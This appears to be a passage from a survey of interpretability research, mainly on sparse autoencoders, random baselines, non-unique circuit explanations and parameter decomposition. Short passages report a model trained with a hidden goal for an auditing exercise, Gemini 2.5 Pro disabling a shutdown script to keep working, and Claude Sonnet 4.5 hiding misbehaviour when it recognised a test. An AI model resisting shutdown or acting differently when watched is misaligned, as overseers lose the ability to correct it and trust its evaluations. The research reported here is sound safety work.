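Researchers can also use SAEs to steer a model by strengthening one of the dictionary's directions while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. It used 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, which should have favored SAEs. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any one of them scored zero overall.

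The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. The table shows average results for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
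| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs steered the model less effectively than a vector calculated by simple subtraction, and asking the model in plain English worked far better than either. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE, so a single score cannot measure a method's general usefulness.

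Much of the SAEs' poor detection came from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Software had generated the feature labels from text that activated each feature, and they acknowledged that these labels often described particular words and missed more abstract concepts. They suggested that better labels might improve the SAEs' results.

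In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried this. They looked for SAE features whose activity predicted the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each subject area and used AxBench's scoring to test how well those features steered a Gemma 2 model. In several subject areas, the features did about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

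This is a partial recovery. The LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and prompting did better on the new topics than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, which shows that some features steer well but does not guarantee that an SAE will contain a good feature for the concept a developer needs. They did show that AxBench's negative result depended on the labels as well as the SAEs.

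### Random networks and random dictionaries

The practical tests compared SAEs with other methods. Another kind of test checks whether the metrics used to evaluate SAEs can distinguish a good SAE from a meaningless one. Researchers had already used this kind of test to show that some saliency maps were flawed.

A transformer with random weights has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Yet *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores for SAE features do not separate such networks from trained ones. One possible reason is that a random network's activations still depend on its input text. An SAE could then find directions that respond to particular words, and descriptions of those directions would be accurate but would not show what a network has learned.

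In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them very common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered three of the 3,200 despite an explained variance of about 0.67. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right features, which undermines the main reason for scoring SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity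 and reconstruction.

Real models have no answer key, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that they prevented from learning properly. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder did. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

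The baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on several common tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of automatic feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An edit might, for example, change the country that a model associates with Paris without changing the language it says people speak there.

Korznikov and colleagues rightly present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. The random baselines also differed in how random they were. The soft-frozen SAE, which did best overall, could still learn a good deal. The Gemma model's activations in the main experiment have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction that starts out perpendicular to a real feature can move until their similarity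 is 0.6 and still satisfy the rule. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score was also clearly lower, at 0.57–0.62. Training therefore does improve the dictionary, but feature descriptions and single-feature detection are poor measures of how much.

Researchers can build this kind of check into the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a set of 35 SAEs trained on artificial data, plus three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect "oracle" that contains the true features. A working benchmark should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

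### Finding things nobody was looking for

Most of these tests gave researchers a known concept and asked which method handled it best. This favours probes and steering vectors, because researchers can build them from examples of that concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for. They think this difference explains much of the conflict between the positive and negative results.

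The DeepMind team came to a similar view. One of its examples is the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers found directions for this by using SAEs to compare familiar and unfamiliar names. Steering with one of these directions changed how readily the model said it didn't know an answer, although the researchers had not been looking for anything to do with refusals.

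An auditing exercise by Samuel Marks and others in 2025 tested discovery more directly. One group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers investigated the model without knowing the goal. SAEs helped them uncover it. This task is closer to the safety problem than labelling headlines, because the investigators had no examples of the goal to build a probe from.

However, the investigators also had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the model. One of the researchers behind the exercise later acknowledged that searching for passages with relevant meanings was a good baseline. The DeepMind team praised the work but doubted that an auditor of a real model would have such obvious clues.

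Ordinary probes can also uncover faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated AI-written from human-written text but mostly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in their dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE still had a practical advantage because it splits a difference between two sets of text into many features that researchers can inspect separately, while a probe gives a single direction. The DeepMind researchers admitted they might never have noticed their own problem with question marks with only linear probes.

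### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues said that they no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though they did not consider SAEs useless. Besides their own experiment, they cited the studies by Kantamneni and by Wu, and another in which SAEs did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

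The team had taken up SAEs because they might make any activation readable. In December 2025, its members felt that they had learned little about whether this was possible during the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had shown that SAEs still worked on larger models and had reduced the reconstruction error, but they did not know how low the error had to be or what a slightly lower error would let anyone do. They learned more when they predicted that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar prompts and found that this was mostly false.

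The team now recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety and then choosing a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models where success would convince researchers that they were getting closer to that goal. The team thinks reconstruction error fails this test because nobody can say which goal it serves.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first, and gives an example from its own work. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that it could finish a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

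Simple methods can also work on a model's internals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in safety tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team would once have expected them to make this kind of steering easier.

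These lessons may also apply to the methods that followed SAEs. The DeepMind team says it found transcoders and crosscoders to have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues had not tried their random baselines on either method, though they say researchers could use the same procedure. If the team is right, moving from SAEs to transcoders changes which part of the computation researchers can describe, but the description is just as hard to judge.

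### Objections to proxy tasks

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about their plan to lie. It could do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that hides its intentions. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to change the task if that happens. This is good advice, but following it depends on the researchers' own judgement, which the task was supposed to keep in check.

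Another worry is that the approach will cut off deep work. The team suggests setting a time limit for open-ended exploration, and aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. A commenter on its December announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone on a short schedule. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team conceded that the most important insights might come from undirected research, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. It described the two-week mark as a time to make a conscious decision about whether to continue.

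The history of SAEs gives some support to both sides. If researchers had strictly required results on practical tasks in late 2023, they might have avoided much of the work on lowering reconstruction error, but they might also have ended the research before anyone found the features for known and unknown names.

Some researchers also object that doing well on a task is not the same as understanding a network, and Leo Gao has argued that the field should still aim for full understanding. The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to understand a mechanism can predict what a particular intervention will do and then check. This is close to what Olah and colleagues wanted from circuits. But a prediction about one behaviour may be correct even if only a small part of the explanation is true. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey's team uses objective tasks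 to confirm a finding at the end of a project, and finds them less helpful for deciding what to explore along the way.

### A late test of a narrower question

Since then, SAEs have lost their special status but haven't disappeared. Jørgensen and Hansen defended them in a May 2026 paper, though they wrote that optimism about SAEs had faded. SAEs often still suffice for the residual stream. In the first half of 2026, researchers developed new ways to label SAE features and better checks on whether those features mean anything.

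Someone who sees turnover as healthy can point out that SAEs lost priority because they failed tests, not because researchers grew bored. Researchers compared SAEs and probes on the same data with the same measure, as we would expect if turnover were healthy. People who had invested in SAEs ran some of the most damaging tests, published the results, and said what SAEs were still good for.

Those who think the field lacks foundations can reply that the tests came late. The main probing and steering studies appeared between January and March 2025, well over a year after the first papers of the wave and after all eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues list. Technology explains little of the delay, since linear probes were years older than the SAEs they beat. Researchers had not agreed that a new method should beat a probe before others built on it. They also had no agreed way to tell whether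 an SAE had found a network's real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that different training runs can give substantially different features.

The tests also showed more about the usefulness of SAEs than about the assumption behind them, that networks represent features as directions and use only a few at a time. Smith and colleagues could not tell why their SAE probes had failed. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. Or it might, but the SAE had missed some of the relevant directions or learned distorted versions. The first explanation would be evidence against the assumption, at least for this concept, while the second would only reveal a flaw in current SAEs.

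A linear probe reads a single direction and a steering vector adds one, so the success of these baselines fits the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. But it provides almost no evidence about whether an activation is a sum of a few such directions from a fixed list, which is the assumption SAEs depend on most.

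## The lack of agreed units and unique explanations

If a network's activations were built from a fixed list of features, different tools should recover the same list, and so should two runs of the same tool. Researchers could then take the features as given and build on them. No unit in mechanistic interpretability is this well established yet, and several studies suggest that many different explanations of the same network can meet the field's usual criteria.

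### What a validated primitive would need

A *validated primitive* is a basic unit, measurement or operation that has passed agreed tests, so later researchers can use it without having to justify it again. Temperature is an example because physicists can define it without mentioning any instrument, thermometers that work on different principles agree closely, and a good thermometer gives the same reading when a measurement is repeated. Similarly, researchers should be able to define a basic unit of neural networks independently of the tool that finds it, recover it with different tools, and find it again when they rerun a tool from a different random start.

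"Feature" is hard to define. Researchers often call every direction in an SAE's dictionary a feature, which means that an SAE finds features by definition. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring a direction to have the right causal effect. But somebody has to supply the concept that the feature stands for, and several overlapping directions may satisfy their definition at once.

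"Circuit" is easier to define. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat a network as a graph of neurons and connections, and a circuit as any part of the graph that contains a path from inputs to outputs. One way to judge a circuit is by how often it disagrees with the full network:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give the same output)

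This definition does not depend on how researchers found the circuit, but it leaves open what to do with the activations outside it. Researchers may set those activations to zero or replace them with average or random values, and a part may look necessary under one choice but not another. A bigger problem is that a great many circuits can have an error of zero.

### A penalty that favours the wrong unit

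Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions single out one set of parameter values. Méloux and colleagues likewise call an explanation identifiable if the data and the method's criteria single it out from the alternatives. An invented example shows how an SAE can fail this test even when it works exactly as designed.

Suppose a network represents two features, French text and legal text. Non-legal French text gives the activation (1, 0), legal text in another language gives (0, 1), and French legal text gives (1, 1). An SAE with two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilds (1, 1) with both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A larger SAE could add the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1, and rebuild (1, 1) with it alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

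| Activation | Penalty with two directions | Penalty with the diagonal added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), French | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), legal | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), French and legal | 2 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4 | 3.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations exactly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. The penalty is lower for the dictionary with a "French legal text" direction, even though the process that generated the activations had no such feature. Counting active directions instead of adding up their strengths also favors that dictionary, with a total of three against four for the other.

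The extra direction also changes what the others mean. In the larger dictionary, the French direction does not activate on French legal text. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case in which a feature for words beginning with L may not respond to "lion" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. Anyone using the French direction to monitor a model for French text would miss the legal documents.

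Collecting more activations would not show which dictionary is right. A network with three features, one of them stored along the diagonal, could produce the same three activations. The two networks would differ only in how their later layers used those activations, which an SAE does not measure.

The answer also depends on the dictionary's size. If the dictionary can hold only two directions, the original pair has the lowest penalty of any pair that rebuilds all three activations. If it can hold three, the diagonal appears. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found comparable effects in language models. They inserted directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching, and concluded that the smaller SAE was incomplete. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification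 Assumptions for Causal Claims*, report that the smaller SAE lacked about a third of the larger one's features.

Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs", which are SAEs trained on the dictionary directions of another SAE. Directions from a large SAE often broke down into combinations of directions from a smaller one, so they were not basic units either. In the French example, a meta-SAE with two directions would split the diagonal into French and legal, each at a strength of 0.71. A meta-SAE with three directions could leave the diagonal whole, so splitting a direction does not prove that the pieces are the network's own units. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who want such units look for other methods, and that everyone else choose an SAE size to suit the task.

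Lin and Liu go further and say that without a canonical set of units, an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary up to rotation. This overstates the problem, because the sparsity penalty rules out most dictionaries. If we rotated the two original directions by 45 degrees, for example, they could no longer rebuild both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with positive strengths.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

The French example assumes that training finds the dictionary with the lowest loss. In practice, SAE training can settle on any of many dictionaries that no small adjustment would improve. Paulo and Belrose measured how much this matters by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the directions in two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a direction as shared if it had the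 same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with about 32,000 directions each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their directions. SAEs with 131,000 directions trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of directions with a match only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the directions in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

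Some of the unmatched directions were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy. The direction paired with it in another run responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses features that are meaningful to people, and its output doesn't show which ones.

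Some SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared more features when the SAEs used the older ReLU design instead of TopK, and when they trained for longer. They also cite earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2, in which over 90% of features recurred. Features that appeared in more runs also tended to have more accurate descriptions, so researchers could train several SAEs and keep only the features they share.

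But a stable feature is not necessarily a correct one. TopK was one of the less stable designs in Paulo and Belrose's tests, yet it recovered far more of the true features than the other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Stability can also be an artefact of how SAEs are trained. Google DeepMind started all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why another team found closely matching features in neighbouring layers.

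### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Circuits have a similar problem, which Méloux and colleagues measured in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. It can use an OR and an AND to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. The outputs are identical, so identifying which method a network uses requires looking inside it.

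The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in those circuits could consistently stand for. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations, or 45,543 in total across the 85 circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. They tested each match with *interchange interventions*, a form of activation patching. Suppose we think certain neurons hold the result of the OR. When both inputs are false, the OR is false and the network outputs false. When only the first input is true, the OR is true. If we copy those neurons' activations from the second run into the first, the output should change to true if the network follows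 the algorithm, because the OR is now true and the AND is still false. The score is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms in this way, and both achieved perfect scores. Between them, they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number among networks with at least one valid explanation rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the approach that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of its circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

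These totals count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, so 85 circuits do not represent 85 different ideas. The same algorithm in two places also counts as two conflicting explanations. But the real totals are higher, because the search in the larger networks left out the bigger circuits and the readings allowed only one neuron per logic gate. The number matters less than the fact that two different algorithms both achieved perfect scores, which shows that the test cannot always distinguish them.

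It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also far larger. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

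### Explaining noise

Criteria that are too loose can also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The scanner measured thousands of small regions, and some seemed to respond when the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

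The same thing can happen with neurons. If a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link to a concept, and each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten neurons will seem to represent the concept even if none does. The high scores for SAE features of networks with random weights are a related reason for caution.

Neuroscientists could fix the problem in the salmon study by demanding stronger evidence from each comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because for many common questions, the record of a network's computations does not determine a unique explanation. A stricter threshold would remove the false alarms among the 10,000 neurons but none of the 85 XOR circuits, because those circuits do compute XOR every time. The paper recommends treating interpretability claims as causal and statistical inferences,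 which would mean stating what else could have produced the same result.

### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu checked how often researchers do this. They distinguish *validation*, which shows that an intervention had the predicted effect, from *identification*, which explains why that effect is evidence for one mechanism rather than another. Inferring a mechanism from an effect requires assumptions. For example, suppose swapping an activation changes a model's answer. Concluding that this activation normally controls the answer assumes that the swap did not switch on some other pathway.

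Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues swapped a direction that seemed to carry a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change from a perpendicular direction in the same part of the activation space, so the first swap had not shown that the model relied on the original direction.

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section stating its identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not mention them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and another three did so with some caveats. The two that separated them were both about how such scores can mislead.

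The second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. This adds little evidence, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the body of the paper. Between 19 and 26 of the papers seemed to treat validation as identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the two coders. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

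The smaller audit is therefore the better evidence, though one person coded the papers, which were not a random sample. It supports the pessimistic reading of turnover in one respect, because unstated assumptions make it harder to answer Meehl's question about which results still hold once researchers retire a method.

The larger audit also contains a hint of progress. Under the stricter counting rule, all six SAE papers treated validation as identification, but only two of the seven activation-patching papers did. Lin and Liu credit the earlier work on patching illusions for the difference, which suggests that researchers can learn from a documented failure. They want conferences to require authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false, though they acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate.

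### Whether several explanations do any harm

Some researchers would accept that explanations are not unique and keep working. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the same motion can be described with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the directions in a model's activations that represent a variable in an algorithm. Critics warned that such methods could activate pathways the model does not normally use. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model.

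This is a good reply when the explanations imply the same result for every intervention anyone might want to make. The two dictionaries in the French example both describe the activation (1, 1) perfectly, but they lead to different results when a developer tries to remove French from it. With two directions, removing French leaves (0, 1), which still represents legal text. With the diagonal added, the French direction is already inactive, so removing it does nothing. Removing the "French legal text" direction instead leaves (0, 0), which loses the legal part too.

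Uniqueness also matters more for some purposes than for others. Someone who wants to steer a model needs only one direction that works, even if others would work as well. Paulo and Belrose mention the more ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features and using the list to check that the model will never lie. For that purpose, it is a serious problem that another run might find a feature for lying that the first run missed.

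### Causal abstraction and its limits

*Causal abstraction* is the best-developed attempt to define a correct explanation formally. It asks whether a simple algorithm is an accurate summary of a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. Researchers first choose a map, *τ*, that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. In the XOR example, *τ* might translate certain activation values of a neuron as "the OR is true" and the rest as "the OR is false". The explanation is consistent if translating and computing give the same result in either order:

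*τ*(network step(*h*)) = algorithm step(*τ*(*h*))

On the left, the network transforms an activation *h* and we translate the result. On the right, we translate *h* first and then apply the algorithm's next step. The two sides should also match after an intervention, and the interchange score measures how closely they do.

This gives researchers with different tools a shared idea of what counts as an error, which is part of what the field lacks on the pessimistic reading. But the XOR experiments show that an explanation can pass the interchange test without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the test applies only part of the theory. Full causal abstraction would also require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify causally any part it leaves out. They think these requirements could help, but they did not show that only one explanation would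 meet them.

Most researchers use a linear map between the network and the algorithm because they assume that networks represent features as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, and its computation is then wrongly attributed to the network. In that case, we would learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

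Researchers therefore have to limit the map, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how far. Requiring a linear map prevents the trivial matches, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Tan scored lowest of the field's three candidate paradigms. If a network stores a variable in a curved pattern, as models seem to do with the days of the week, a linear map could reject a correct explanation. Causal abstraction can define a correct explanation precisely only after researchers have decided how networks encode information.

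### Finding the units in the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid making this decision in advance. It looks for units in the weights and in effect defines a feature by the mechanism the feature activates. By this definition, "French legal text" is a feature of a model only if some part of the weights responds to it.

The method writes each table of weights, *W*, as a sum of simple pieces:

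*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *uₙvₙ*ᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, *v*, and writes its result along another, *u*. A piece is necessary for a given token if removing it would change the model's output. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible necessary for each token. Training also requires that the unnecessary pieces can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the output.

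The last requirement prevents the SAE's mistake with the diagonal. Suppose the next layer simply copies both numbers in the activation forward. One piece can copy the French number and another the legal number, and French legal text uses both pieces. There can't be a third piece only for French legal text, because it would need to have no effect on (1, 0) or (0, 1), where it is supposed to be unnecessary. The pieces are linear, so its effect on (1, 1) would be the sum of those two effects, which is also zero.

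Suppose instead that the next layer contains a neuron that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two numbers. This neuron fires only on French legal text. A single piece that reads along the diagonal can drive it, so in this case the diagonal is a real unit. The activations are the same in both cases, but parameter decomposition can give different results because it depends on what the network does next.

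Until recently, researchers had mainly shown this on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) handled models only slightly larger and more complex than its predecessor could. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) moved on to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They mainly changed the method by making it harder for a piece to pass as unnecessary. Earlier versions switched off the supposedly unnecessary pieces at random, while the new one also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

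Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model's 24 weight tables into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed for each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it". Some behaviours that researchers usually attribute to single attention heads were spread across several. For example, one pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in many heads at once. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to those tokens, whereas removing most other comparable pieces had little effect.

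Parameter decomposition also seems less sensitive to dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the original number of possible pieces, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active features in their transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size. In a second check, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for parameter decomposition. This check is less convincing because the pieces from parameter decomposition rarely match closely between runs, which leaves little chance of a double match.

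Stability across random starts is the method's weakest result. Bushnaq and colleagues compared each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared across runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders for single layers, trained to copy each layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders spanning several layers, trained to copy each layer | 0.61 |
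| Transcoders for single layers, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders spanning several layers, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition, reading directions | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole pieces before training | 0.01 |

Parameter decomposition does at least as well as transcoders trained on the same kind of goal, but much worse than transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and would rather have a method that is faithful to the network than one that always gives the same answer. If they are right, no method could meet the stability requirement for a validated primitive without an arbitrary rule for choosing among good answers.

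There is some evidence that parameter decomposition is more faithful than transcoders. Transcoders trained on the model's final output gave results that depended heavily on whether each one received the original activations or activations that already contained earlier transcoders' errors. Switching between the two after training made the loss in performance 3 to 20 times larger. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying the model. Parameter decomposition gave similar results either way, though the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for.

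The decomposition's faithfulness is still limited. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A more intensive search for damaging combinations of pieces also broke the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some pieces that the method marked as unnecessary could therefore change the output drastically. The team does not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but has not settled how much robustness is enough.

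The model is also small by current standards. Llama 3 8B, on which Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs, is about 120 times larger. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter worried that the method depends on each piece being necessary for only a few tokens, whereas the circuits behind deception in a dangerous model might be active much of the time. A team member replied that the method had found the pair that attends to recent tokens, even though that pair is active on nearly every token. The team member conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were always in use.

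Even a larger and more stable version would leave the definition incomplete. The pieces are supposed to be as simple as possible, and Bushnaq and colleagues encourage this by limiting what each piece can read and write and by penalising pieces that are necessary too often. They describe these rules as stand-ins, because nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Different rules could split the same weights into different units.

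## Findings that outlast the methods that produced them

Even without agreed units, a field can throw out a method and keep what it learned with it. If turnover in interpretability is healthy, sound findings should hold up when other researchers check them later. Researchers have checked three findings enough to tell whether they held up: induction heads, the way small networks learn to combine permutations, and a circuit that picks the right name to finish a sentence.

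### Induction heads

An induction head relies on another attention head, in an earlier layer, to continue a repeated sequence. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursleys" appears several times as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's activation, so the activation at "leys" records that "urs" came before it. When the model next reaches "urs", the induction head attends to the earlier "leys" and copies it into the prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. However, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", it makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

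Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large language models. In-context learning is the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text better. They measured it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, at two points in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

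"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. It tracked an in-context learning score, which measures how much better a model predicts tokens late in its context than early ones. In models with at least two layers, the score rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads appeared during the same short period. One-layer models showed neither change. They cannot form induction heads, which require a pair of attention heads in different layers.

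Olsson and colleagues then altered the networks. An attention head compares what it is looking for with a "key" at each token, and they let each head blend in the previous token's key:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the key for token *j*, and the network learns *s*, a value between 0 and 1. The blend performs the same function as the earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

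Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational, and that something else developing at the same moment, such as a general ability to combine layers, might have produced both changes. Later work seemed to support their hypothesis that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) blocked the characteristic attention pattern in some of the induction heads of Llama 3 8B. This hurt performance about as much as removing those heads.

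*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) described another mechanism. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, certain attention heads produce a compact representation of the task. If researchers average these heads' outputs over many such prompts and add the result to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model will often do the task anyway. Only some of these heads behaved like induction heads on random repeated text.

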